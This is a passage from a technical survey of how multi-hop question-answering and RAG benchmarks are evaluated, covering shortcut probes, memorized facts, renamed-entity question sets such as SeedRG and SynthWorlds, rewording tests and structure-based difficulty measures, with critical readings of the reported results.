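Trivedi and colleagues compared the two methods on a measure that combines answers with the identification of supporting sentences. A model using disconnected reasoning could earn 47 points on the questions with fake documents, 36 on their three-part tests, and 33 when they combined the methods.

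*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) extends the idea to longer chains. It starts from MuSiQue, replaces the facts with invented ones, and uses a language model to write false chains that leave the correct one at different hops, with four false chains for a four-hop question. The false entities match the type of the correct ones, so a model can't pick the answer just because it is the only person or date.

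After the switch to invented facts, the false chains lowered exact-match accuracy from 24.8% to 19.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and from 50.9% to 47.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's main results list 44.3% for Gemini instead of 47.7%, so the effect on Gemini may be twice as large. Even so, it is much smaller than the drop in 2019. One reason might be that the false chains also use different relations from the correct chain, so a model could reject them by comparing their wording with the question. Yun and colleagues warn that the generated text may also have stylistic quirks that models can exploit.

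### Filtering out shortcuts during construction

Trivedi and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts from MuSiQue by filtering the pairs of single-hop questions before combining them into multi-hop questions. The first filter removed pairs if a trained model could answer the first question without any documents. The second filter hid the name linking the second question to the first, and removed pairs if the model could still answer the second question when given the right paragraph and nine distractors. About three quarters of the first questions passed, but only 26.5% of the second questions did.

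They also made the distractors harder to dismiss. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the irrelevant ones answer other single-hop questions in the collection, so a model can't pick out the useful paragraphs by their general style or subject.

They then trained models that each lacked some of the information required for the intended reasoning, and compared the models' F1 scores on three benchmarks. The training sets were the same size.

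| What the model could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and one selected paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question without documents | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Documents without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Partial evidence in the DiRe probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that isn't given the question can still get half the available points, presumably because the documents and the few templates make the likely answer easy to spot.

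MuSiQue has the lowest score in every row of the table, but it is also harder for models that have all the information. The type of model used for the DiRe scores reached 79.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue when it had the question and all the documents. Its DiRe score is about 80% of its score on the full task for both benchmarks. This comparison is rough because Trivedi and colleagues trained separate models for the probe and the full task, but it suggests that much of MuSiQue's advantage in the table comes from its difficulty.

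On MuSiQue, one model that read everything at once scored about 42 on two-, three- and four-hop questions alike. Another, which split each question into steps and answered them in order, scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 respectively. A model that works through every step should do worse on longer chains, so the flat score suggests that the first model often jumped to the last step.

The filters' results also depend on the models used to run them. When Trivedi and colleagues reapplied the filters to the finished validation set with newly trained models, 21% of the second questions failed. Those models were Longformers, which are very small by current standards, and a stronger model would probably find more shortcuts. Researchers still test new systems on MuSiQue, as in *ConRAG* (2026), so it makes sense to repeat the check with a current model before relying on the dataset's questions.

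### Unanswerable questions for current RAG systems

MuSiQue also has a version that pairs each question with a copy whose documents lack one of the needed answers. A system must identify which copy is answerable. The model that uses only one paragraph scored 35.7 on the ordinary test questions and 2.3 on the pairs.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, apply a similar idea to RAG systems that search large collections. Their questions, called CRUMQs after the words in the title, need information that the system's collection doesn't contain. A five-step procedure generates them:

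1. A language model extracts topics from a collection's existing user requests and relevant documents.
2. Software gathers recent articles on each topic from outside sources such as Google News, PubMed and bioRxiv.
3. A language model writes multi-hop questions from groups of two to six passages, at least one of which comes from an outside article.
4. The software retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the original collection, and a language model checks that they don't answer the question.
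5. A language model writes out the reasoning, and the procedure discards questions with the wrong number of hops or with low ratings for quality.

The procedure produced 3,048 questions for two collections, NeuCLIR and TREC RAG 2025. Liu, Li and colleagues first tested whether RAG systems respond acceptably when the evidence is missing, for example by declining to answer. They tried four retrieval set-ups with GPT-4o, then compared GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro using the same retrieval method. Between 23% and 28% of these three models' responses were acceptable, compared with 28% to 67% on simpler unanswerable questions from an earlier method, UAEval4RAG.

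In a separate test for shortcuts, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given all the documents needed to answer the questions, including the outside articles. They answered with full evidence and again under the DiRe probe. Liu, Li and colleagues define cheatability as the probe score divided by the score with full evidence. It was as high as 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG but no higher than 23.6% on CRUMQs, and they report a reduction in cheatability of up to 81.0%.

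The result is good evidence that MultiHop-RAG is a poor test of multi-hop reasoning. It is weaker evidence about earlier benchmarks in general, because MultiHop-RAG was the only one compared. It is also somewhat unclear what the new questions measure. Even with all the documents, no model scored above 31.9 on them, while scores on MultiHop-RAG reached 84.4. The questions could require demanding reasoning, but the low scores could also come from faulty reference answers or from correct answers in different words, which an overlap score penalizes. Llama 3.3 70B wrote and checked the questions, and people reviewed only a subset. Before using such a set, an evaluator should have people answer a sample of the questions with the full documents.

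### When the check misleads

A model may answer correctly from partial evidence because it remembers the missing fact. If the Cold War document is missing, a current model can supply the date from memory and match it to India's independence. The model has then connected two facts, but the probe counts this as disconnected reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their probe unfairly penalizes models for such knowledge. This matters much more now than in 2020, because current models can recall most of what is in Wikipedia.

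Discarding questions that a model answers without documents helps only partly, because the model may have memorized one fact and need a document only for the other. A better check is to ask for each intermediate fact separately. Yun and colleagues give the example "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" A model that was given only a paragraph about Greenfield, Indiana, correctly answered Hancock County. When asked where Dismore was born, it responded that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently picked the county mentioned in the paragraph without having memorized the birthplace. MuSiQue includes the intermediate questions and answers, so this check is easy to run on it.

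Memorized facts also affect tests with missing evidence. On CRUMQs, the three RAG systems correctly answered 12% to 19% of the questions, although their collections supposedly lacked the information. A model that has memorized the missing fact may be right to answer, but a test of whether it detects missing evidence would count that answer as a failure.

Some apparent shortcuts are legitimate routes to the answer. If a history article says that India became independent in the year the Cold War began, a system that retrieves the article doesn't need two separate documents. Such an article is unlikely to be among HotpotQA's ten supplied paragraphs, but a collection of millions of documents may well contain one, which makes the question a poor test of multi-hop reasoning. Redundancy also makes the probe harder to run on search agents. Deleting a labelled document from the collection doesn't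 remove the fact if other documents repeat it, and on the open web the evaluator can't delete anything.

A system can also pass the probe and still overfit to a pattern. The work-to-creator routine in the Vonnegut example joins two documents, so it fails when either is missing, and the probe detects no problem.

A shortcut filter also doesn't prevent models from exploiting overlap with the training data. When Trivedi and colleagues kept MuSiQue's filters but divided the questions randomly into training and test sets, the model that is given only one paragraph scored 85.1 instead of 32.0. The same single-hop questions and answers could occur in both sets, so the model could often pick out an answer it had seen in training.

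Filtering out questions with shortcuts can also change which patterns a benchmark contains, because some relations are easier to guess than others. An evaluator who does this should apply the same probe, with the same model, to the seen and unseen groups, and then count the patterns again.

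## Replacing the facts while keeping the reasoning structure

A test that removes documents can fail because the model supplies the missing facts from memory. An evaluator can avoid this by replacing the real people, places and dates in the question and its documents with invented ones, while keeping the links between them the same. The model then has to get the facts from the documents. If accuracy falls, memory may have inflated the original score, but the replacement may also have made the question harder or invalid.

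### How much models answer from memory

Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to answer MuSiQue questions without documents, and it had an F1 score of 4.6. Later models do far better without documents. *Hi-Q* (2026) reports 21.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 37.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also often supplied bridge entities that the system had not retrieved, so memory can help with the search as well as the answer.

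*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) compares answers from memory with those of a plain RAG system on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Without documents, 44% of the answers were exactly right on HotpotQA, 37% on MuSiQue and 55% on 2WikiMultihopQA. With retrieval, the figures were 64%, 50% and 72%. Memory alone could therefore account for roughly 70% to 75% of the RAG system's score.

These measurements depend on whether the model may decline to answer. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a model tested without documents correctly answered 67% of a set of HotpotQA questions when it had to give its best guess. A first test had seemed to show no leakage because the model declined to answer when its confidence was low. Requiring a best guess revealed no usable knowledge of the answers to BrowseComp-Plus, so leakage is much worse on some benchmarks than on others.

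### How SeedRG builds new questions

Liu and colleagues developed a procedure called SeedRG that turns an existing question and its documents into a new set with invented names. It has four steps:

1. A language model extracts the reasoning graph of the question and a second graph of the facts in the documents.
2. For each entity, the model proposes a replacement of the same type that other models are unlikely to know, such as another composer for a composer. The new names go into the question, the answer and the documents.
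3. The procedure extracts both graphs again and discards the new version if either graph has changed.
4. A language model tries to answer the new question three times without documents. If any of the three responses contains the correct answer, the procedure rejects the question and tries other names.

One of the original questions asks for the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, who is Italian-Scottish. In the new version, the band is called Mellow Vibes Harmony and the singer is Galician-Welsh. Each question allows many such replacements, so evaluators can generate a fresh set once models have learned the old one.

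Asking a language model for new questions works less well. Liu and colleagues told a model to use different facts and to make the documents necessary, but it still wrote questions about facts that other models had already learned, such as the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. GPT-5 could answer 19% of the questions modelled on HotpotQA without documents. The reasoning graphs also had up to 38% more or fewer links than the originals, whereas SeedRG's stayed within 5%.

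The last step of SeedRG depends on the model that runs it. Liu and colleagues generated their questions with GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model may know or guess answers that GPT-4o-mini doesn't. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over long case files, uses three models from two families and removes a question if at least two of them answer it correctly without the files. This makes the filter less dependent on what one model knows. But the instructions tell the models to abstain when they aren't confident, so the filter misses questions they would have guessed correctly.

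### Leakage error and answerability

Liu and colleagues judge a benchmark by two measures:

- Leakage error is the model's accuracy without documents, and should be low.
- Answerability accuracy is its accuracy with the gold context (the documents known to contain the needed facts) minus its accuracy without documents, and should be high.

They tested GPT-5 on 74 HotpotQA questions and the 74 new versions.

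| GPT-5 on HotpotQA | Original questions | SeedRG questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without documents (leakage error) | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| Correct with gold context | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| Answerability accuracy | 33.8 points | 41.8 points |

GPT-5 answered 37 of the original questions from memory but only one of the new ones, so SeedRG almost eliminated leakage here. Answerability rose by 8 points, even though GPT-5 answered only about half as many questions correctly when it had the right documents (the gold context). The measure rises whenever accuracy without documents falls further than accuracy with them. It can't show that the new questions are answerable, so evaluators should check gold-context accuracy directly.

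The paper claims that SeedRG cuts leakage by at least 78%, but its results support this for only seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy without documents fell by 71% on HotpotQA (from 45.9% to 13.5%) and by 67% on WikiHop (from 38.6% to 12.9%). Liu and colleagues use the names WikiHop and 2WikiMultihopQA for the same test set, although these are different datasets. On their third dataset, QASC, which has multiple-choice science questions with eight options, models still answered 14% to 17% of the new versions correctly without documents, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing.

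The claims about comparing RAG systems are weaker. Liu and colleagues tested four systems:

- HippoRAG and GraphRAG organize the documents as graphs of facts.
- OGRAG organizes them by a scheme of concepts that experts define.
- SemanticRAG ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question.

According to the paper, all four systems score within 3 points of each other on the original HotpotQA questions, but HippoRAG does better than OGRAG and GraphRAG on the new ones. The table shows the gap between the best and worst systems in percentage points.

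| Model that writes the answers | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, SeedRG | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

The 3-point figure holds only for GPT-5. On WikiHop, the gaps between systems are wider on the original questions than on the new ones for all three models. HippoRAG also beats OGRAG and GraphRAG on both original datasets, so that ranking was visible without the new questions. With only 70 to 74 questions per dataset, some of these differences could be due to chance.

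### Whether the new questions are equally hard

Liu and colleagues say that SeedRG preserves difficulty because it preserves the reasoning graph. But accuracy with the gold context fell for every model on every dataset, which is odd if difficulty was preserved. Some of the drop was inevitable, because a model that remembers the answer to an original question doesn't need to understand the documents, and it can't rely on memory for the new questions.

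A rough calculation gives the expected size of this effect. Suppose a model remembers a share *m* of the answers and always gets those right, and works out a share *r* of the rest from the documents. Its accuracy with the gold context is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*. For GPT-5 on HotpotQA, *m* is 0.500 and the accuracy is 0.838, so *r* is 0.676. If the new names only stopped GPT-5 from remembering answers, it should answer about 68% of the new questions correctly, but it answered 43% correctly.

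| Model and dataset | Original accuracy with gold context | Expected after losing only memory | Actual SeedRG accuracy with gold context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, HotpotQA | 84% | 68% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HotpotQA | 93% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HotpotQA | 81% | 73% | 51% |
| GPT-5, WikiHop | 83% | 54% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, WikiHop | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, WikiHop | 81% | 69% | 57% |

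In five of the six cases, scores on the new questions were 10 to 24 points lower than the loss of memory would explain. The calculation isn't much use for QASC, where the models remember or guess most of the answers. It also assumes that the questions a model remembers would otherwise be as easy as the rest, which may be wrong. But memory could explain GPT-5's whole drop on HotpotQA only if GPT-5 could work out just 19% of the answers it remembers, compared with 68% of those it doesn't.

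So something besides memory probably changed. Liu and colleagues showed that accuracy falls when they rewire the graphs, so structure affects difficulty, but other things may affect it too. The unfamiliar names may have made the questions harder. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) found that the models of the time made more mistakes on five datasets after a simple change of names. The automatic replacement may also have introduced errors, such as changing a name in one document but not in another.

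Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of unfamiliar names much more carefully in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each, and generated ten invented versions of every text. Hand-written rules keep the new texts coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. The reviewers had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs. Liu and colleagues report no human check of the SeedRG questions.

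Nine models given the text lost 1.3 to 5.3 points overall when the names and numbers were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, went from 95.7% to 92.3%. On reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names, the models lost 6.5 to 8.1 points. These questions need only one short text each, so invented names may lower scores less than they would on multi-hop questions. Still, unfamiliar names alone seem unlikely to lower GPT-5's HotpotQA score by another 24 points.

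Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether the models' wrong answers came directly from memory. Among wrong answers to reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the real fact from the original article. Familiar names seem to help models reason in some less direct way, which the experiments don't identify.

Accuracy fell as the share of invented names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Giving a real person an invented birthplace makes the text contradict what the model learned in training, a conflict that doesn't arise when the person is also invented. An automatic procedure that misses some names could therefore lower scores without making the reasoning harder.

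### Real and invented worlds in parallel

In the experiments described so far, models received the right documents. A RAG system also has to find them, and invented names may affect retrieval too. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) studies this with two matching document collections, one about the real world and one about an invented world with the same structure.

A language model renamed everything with a proper name in a connected set of facts from Wikidata. Related names changed together, so when Vancouver became Metronis, George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, became Altheon Metronis. All dates moved by 39 years. A language model then wrote a document about each entity using the invented names, and converted it to the real names afterwards. Writing the invented version first kept the model from adding things it knew about the real entity.

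To check whether the real subjects were still recognizable, Gu and colleagues told a model that each page described something real under another name and asked what it was. They removed every page the model identified. Each collection has 6,290 documents and its own version of the 1,200 multi-hop questions, which use the same six graph shapes as MuSiQue. Two of the researchers compared 28 pages with their 798 source facts and found no contradictions.

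The table gives F1 scores for GPT-5-mini. In the last row, the model received ten documents that included all the necessary ones.

| What the model had | Real names | Invented names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| One round of retrieval | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Retrieval alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Gold context with distractors | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |

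When given the right documents, models did no worse on questions with invented names, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did 5 points better. This is further evidence that SeedRG's procedure made its questions harder in some other way, most likely by introducing errors.

The gap remains when the system retrieves the documents itself. With one round of retrieval, the top five results included 56% of the necessary documents in the real collection but only 45% in the invented one. The retriever, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to build its index, and Gu and colleagues suspect that such retrievers work less well with unfamiliar material. Memory probably widens the gap, because a model that fails to retrieve a document about a real person may have memorized the missing fact. Alternating retrieval with reasoning reduced the gap to 16 points for GPT-5-mini and to 8.5 for Gemini.

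Memory also helps an agent decide where to look. In a second task, GPT-5-mini had to get from one page to another by following links. Even when it could read the full text of each page, it reached the target 52% of the time in the real collection and 31% in the invented one.

An evaluator who omits the gold-context condition can't separate these effects. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) sampled questions from seven benchmarks, had GPT-5 rewrite them to be about fictional entities, and added matching documents to a copy of Wikipedia. "Taylor Swift", for example, became "Lila Starling". A 7-billion-parameter search agent trained with Search-R1 averaged 38.5% exact-match accuracy on the seven benchmarks, but scored only 3.4% on the new set, FictionalHot.

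Li and colleagues conclude that FictionalHot isolates reasoning ability, partly because their own agent scored about the same with a small model as with a larger one (5.9% and 6.1%). But both models would also score about the same if the retriever rarely found the new documents, or if the documents often lacked the answer. They report no test with the correct documents supplied, so the cause of the large drop in scores is unknown.

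### Right answers through wrong steps

Replacing the facts doesn't remove shortcuts. If the author and novel in the Vonnegut question get new names, the documents still mention only one person known for a satirical novel. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) checks for this problem by asking about the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

They had a language model replace the names and key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. Next, they used a language model to generate a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage, along with the sub-questions that lead to each answer. People checked the passages and the questions.

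GPT-4 answered 69.9% of a sample of HotpotQA questions exactly right, but only 53.1% of the new two-hop questions. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to memorized facts in HotpotQA. Tighidet and colleagues point out, however, that the two sets contain different questions, so the new ones may be harder. A smaller experiment is more convincing because it edits passages from HotpotQA itself. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 65.6% after names and phrases were replaced, and to 63.5% after the translation. The total drop of 8 points is about half the difference in the main comparison.

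Wu and colleagues checked whether each model also got both sub-questions right on the new two-hop questions. GPT-4 gave the correct final answer to 44.3% of the two-hop questions, but missed at least one sub-question in about a fifth of those cases. GPT-3.5 was correct on 31.0% and missed at least one sub-question in more than half of those cases. The newer o1-preview did better, with 54.1% correct and a missed sub-question in about a sixth of those cases.

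Models are unlikely to have recalled these answers from memory, because the facts are invented. Some of the answers probably came from shortcuts, but the scoring may exaggerate how many. It requires an exact match, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this marks "Messi" as wrong when the reference answer is "Lionel Messi". A model could therefore answer a sub-question correctly and still appear to have skipped a step. Evaluators should accept alternative names and combine this check with the tests for disconnected reasoning.

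### Carrying a reasoning trap into new questions

SeedRG and SynthWorlds preserve whole reasoning graphs. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSEVAL*, instead preserve the step at which a model failed. They collected GPT-5.2's mistakes on HotpotQA and other datasets, and had a language model write a "difficulty card" for each one that names the step that went wrong and the feature of the input that caused it. In one example, a question asks which of two plans is cheaper per month, and the model fails because it doesn't notice that one price is monthly and the other yearly.

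If the original source contained everything needed to answer the question, the procedure writes a fictional source and then a plan for a new question. The plan specifies the evidence, the difficult step, and a distractor that leads to a plausible wrong answer if the model skips that step. Two language-model reviewers then check that the question is answerable and that the trap is present. Human annotators agreed that the intended trap was present in 90% of the sampled questions about texts.

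The ten models tested answered only 14% to 28% of these text questions correctly. Every question was derived from one that a strong model had already got wrong, so the low scores don't mean the models had overfitted to HotpotQA. The method is useful for checking whether a known weakness recurs with new facts, but it can't show whether a system's strengths depend on familiar patterns, because it starts only from failures.

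### Familiar patterns with unfamiliar facts

A system that has overfitted to a reasoning pattern can pass all of these tests if they use that pattern, because its routine works equally well on invented names, as in the Vonnegut example. If a system scores 80% on both the original and the renamed questions, it evidently doesn't need to remember the facts, but we can't tell from these scores whether it can handle many other kinds of question. SeedRG discards every question whose graph has changed, so the structure always stays familiar.

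For the same reason, a lower score after the replacement isn't evidence of overfitting to a reasoning structure. It might be evidence of overfitting to the questions' wording if that changed too, as it did when GPT-5 rewrote the questions for FictionalHot. An evaluator can separate the effects of new names and new wording by first replacing only the names, then rewording the questions in a second version.

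Replacing the facts is still worth doing before a test on held-out patterns, because a model may remember more about the subjects of the seen questions than about those of the unseen ones, and this alone could produce a gap in scores. The effect of replacing facts also depends on the kind of question. In MemoReason, when the answers changed with the names, models lost 7 to 16 points on questions that required non-numerical inference, but only 1 to 7 points on arithmetic. The evaluator should therefore replace the facts in both the seen and the unseen questions, and check that models can still answer each group when they have the gold context.

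## Changing the reasoning structure or the wording of the question

Replacing the names in a question leaves its pattern intact, so a system that depends on the pattern can still pass. To detect that dependence, an evaluator has to change the pattern by rephrasing the question, changing how its facts connect, or removing the words that spell out the steps. The table shows each change applied to a question about the Australian footballer Kane Cornes. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies the original question and the version without the steps, and the other two versions are illustrations.

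| Change | Question | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | |
| Rephrase it | Kane Cornes has a brother. Who is married to that brother's stepmother? | Facts and reasoning structure |
| Change the structure | Which brother of Kane Cornes is a stepson of Graham Cornes's wife? | Facts |
| Remove the steps | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Answer |

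If accuracy falls after a faithful rephrasing, the system was sensitive to the wording, because the required reasoning hasn't changed. A drop after the reasoning structure changes is harder to interpret, since the new structure may be more difficult. Removing the steps from a question changes its wording but also gives the system less information.

### Rewording the question

A model can learn to associate a sentence's grammar with a type of answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* using syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the sequence adverb, verb, name, verb. A model that correctly answered "France" gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence but no meaning.

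To control what the models learned, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 statements made from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact had its own grammatical template. For example, statements linking something to its country followed the grammar of "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The wording was deliberately vague so that it gave no clue to the type of fact.

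They then tested the models on each fact in its own template and in templates for other types of fact, such as a country in the template for genres. They also varied the wording. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on each variation, with Paris questions as examples.

| Variation | Illustration | Fact's own template | Another type's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | Where is Paris located? | 92% | 51% |
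| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 43% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 49% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 22% | 27% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 75% | 63% |

The first row is the most informative because the model had seen both the fact and the template in training, but never together, and its accuracy fell by 41 points. If the template had been unfamiliar for all facts, the drop could have been due to the new wording alone. Substituting antonyms made almost no difference, although it should have changed what the sentence meant.

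Unfamiliar grammar also lowered scores less than familiar grammar from the wrong type of fact. The model scored 75% on paraphrases but 51% when the wording belonged to another type of fact, and the smaller and larger models also did better on paraphrases. A test that only paraphrases questions may therefore underestimate how much a system depends on their wording.

But grammar can't be the whole explanation. Replacing the words with random ones of the same parts of speech keeps the template, so a model that relied on grammar alone should have scored high, as Shaib and colleagues' own diagnostic guide predicts. The three models scored only 13% to 24%. They probably relied on a combination of grammar and fluent wording.

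The paper's evidence about commercial models is weaker. In classifying tweets by sentiment, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% for templates classed as belonging to the task and 36% for the others. But Shaib and colleagues grouped the templates by whether the model had answered correctly with the exact wording. The second group therefore contains templates on which GPT-4o had already failed, so GPT-4o would probably do worse on their synonyms whatever the cause. The researchers also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the dataset the templates came from.

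None of these experiments tests RAG. The fine-tuned models had to recall facts, whereas a RAG system can read them in a document, which may make it less sensitive to wording. The training data also used only one template for each type of fact, so wording and fact type were much more strongly associated than in most benchmarks. A benchmark generated from a few dozen templates might come closer to that level of association.

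The design is still useful for testing a RAG system. Besides ordinary paraphrases, an evaluator can word one type of question like another. "Of the directors of *La La Land* and *Tenet*, the one born first made which film?" requires a comparison but reads more like a bridge question. The evaluator can also keep the template and change one word. Replacing "first" with "last" in "Which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*?" should change the answer from *Tenet* to *La La Land*. A system that still answers *Tenet* may be responding to the template and ignoring the changed word.

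Rewording a question can also change which passages the retriever finds. Running each version with the gold context as well would show whether the generator or the retriever is sensitive to the wording. Evaluators should check that each paraphrase asks the same thing as the original question, because a slight change of meaning would look like a failure of the system.

### Rewiring the links between facts

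Liu and colleagues used their SeedRG questions, which have invented names, to test the effect of structure. They broke the documents into subject-relation-object triples and generated two versions of new passages from them. One preserved the links between the entities, while the other kept the entities but rearranged the links by cyclic permutation, for example by moving the first item in a list to the end and the rest up one place.

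Accuracy was close to that on the ordinary SeedRG questions when the links were preserved, so turning the documents into triples and back had little effect on accuracy. Rearranging the links consistently lowered it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the graph's structure determines how difficult the reasoning is.

A drop like this could also come from pattern dependence, if the models had learned to expect certain arrangements of facts, or from rearranged passages that no longer make sense. The paper doesn't specify which part of each triple moves, but the MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" shows what can happen if the objects move.

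| Original triple | Triple after the objects move |
|---|---|
| Billy Giles, died in, Belfast | Billy Giles, died in, Northern Ireland |
| Belfast, part of, Northern Ireland | Belfast, part of, pound sterling |
| Northern Ireland, currency, pound sterling | Northern Ireland, currency, Belfast |

A model that follows the new text will answer that the currency is Belfast. It will be marked wrong if the reference answer is still the pound sterling, even though it read the text correctly. If the reference answer has been changed to Belfast, the model must name a city as a currency to be marked correct.

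Liu and colleagues don't report checking whether the rearranged passages were coherent or still supported the answers. Until someone checks, incoherent passages seem the most likely explanation for at least part of the drop. The experiment also gives no reason to attribute the drop to pattern dependence rather than difficulty, because it doesn't compare models trained on the original structures with models that weren't.

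A better test would leave the documents unchanged and ask a different question about them. The documents behind the *La La Land* and *Tenet* comparison also support "In what year was the director of *Tenet* born?" and "Which film's director was born in 1970?" The first question goes from film to director to birth year, and the second reverses that order. The passages remain true and coherent, and each question has a clear answer, though the questions may differ in difficulty.

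*GRS-QA* changes only a description of the reasoning, which had little effect. It represents the supporting sentences of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue questions as graphs, with arrows showing the order in which to use them. Models received the sentences alone, with the correct graph, or with an altered graph that might reverse an arrow or add an irrelevant sentence. On two-hop chains, GPT-3.5's F1 score was 80 with the sentences alone, 82 with the correct graph and 83 with the altered one. GPT-4o-mini scored between 62 and 64 on four-hop chains in all three conditions.

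*GRS-QA* reports that altered graphs sometimes lowered scores, for example on questions with one branching four-hop structure. A language model judged 79% of GPT-3.5's answers to these questions correct when GPT-3.5 was given the right graph, and 71% when it was given the altered one. Only 14 questions had this structure, so the difference is one answer. The models could apparently work out how the sentences connected without the graph's arrows. An evaluator who wants to change the reasoning structure therefore has to change the question or the facts, not just the annotation.

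### Keeping difficulty and structure apart

*GRS-QA*'s labels are more useful for comparing questions of the same length but different shape. *GRS-QA* identifies 12 structures in the three benchmarks, although the two most common make up about 85% of the questions. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on four of these structures. The branching questions combine two separate lines of clues at the last step. The last two columns give the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini itself judged correct.

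| Structure | F1 with gold context | Judged correct with gold context | Judged correct with retrieved sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop chain | 85 | 90% | 73% |
| Three-hop chain | 63 | 75% | 28% |
| Four-hop chain | 62 | 71% | 34% |
| Four-hop branching | 44 | 68% | 46% |

Scores on the branching questions are 18 points lower than on chains of the same length under F1, but only 3 points lower when the judge grades the answers. Much of the F1 gap may therefore come from correct answers worded differently from the reference. An evaluator who used only F1 could mistake this difference in wording for a weakness with branching structures.

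Retrieval accounts for much of the difference between short and long chains. Moving from two hops to three lowered the judged score by 15 points with the gold context and by 45 points with retrieved sentences. Even the 15-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of the extra hop, because the two-hop chains come from all three benchmarks, while the longer ones come only from MuSiQue, which its makers designed to be difficult.

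Lee, Kwon and Jin (2025), in *GRADE*, instead keep the structure fixed and vary the difficulty. They built a graph of facts from news articles published between July 2024 and April 2025, then generated questions from chains of two to five hops. For each question *q*, they measured how similar its text was to each passage needed for the answer, and defined retrieval difficulty as

D(q) = 1 − min<sub>i</sub> s(q, c<sub>i</sub>)

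where *s* is the similarity between the question and passage *c<sub>i</sub>*. If a question needs three passages with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, its retrieval difficulty is 0.7. The least similar passage determines the result because missing even one passage can break the chain.

They sorted the questions into a grid by number of hops and retrieval difficulty, with four levels of each. OpenAI's o1-mini got 24% of the easiest sports questions (two hops, lowest retrieval difficulty) wrong and 57% of the hardest. For health questions, the error rate rose from 22% to 64%. Every question is a chain, so the basic shape of the reasoning stayed the same. A model could therefore do similarly worse on a benchmark's unseen patterns without any overfitting, if those patterns happened to use longer chains or passages that are harder to retrieve.

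Lee and colleagues also report strong positive correlations between retrieval difficulty and accuracy, which would mean that models do better on harder questions. Their explanation and error rates indicate the opposite, so the sign is probably a mistake. Each correlation is also calculated from the averages of just four groups, so a high value is weaker evidence than it seems.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by comparing a familiar structure with an unfamiliar one at the same number of hops and a similar retrieval difficulty. Matching the difficulty scores is better than matching the four levels in the grid. A longer chain needs more passages, so its least similar passage will usually be further from the question. If the evaluator forms the levels separately for each chain length, the highest level for five hops could be much harder than the highest for two. Even a close match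 doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, because the scores don't measure how hard the facts are to combine once the system has found them.

### Removing the hints from the question

Many multi-hop questions reveal what to look for at each step. Song and colleagues distinguish path hints, which give the sequence of steps, from specification hints, which describe the answer by a combination of properties that only one entity has. They argue that HotpotQA contains path hints and BrowseComp contains specification hints. Their benchmark, WebDetective, removes both.

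| Form | Kane Cornes question | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Path hint | Who is the husband of his brother's stepmother? | Look up the brother, then the stepmother, then the husband |
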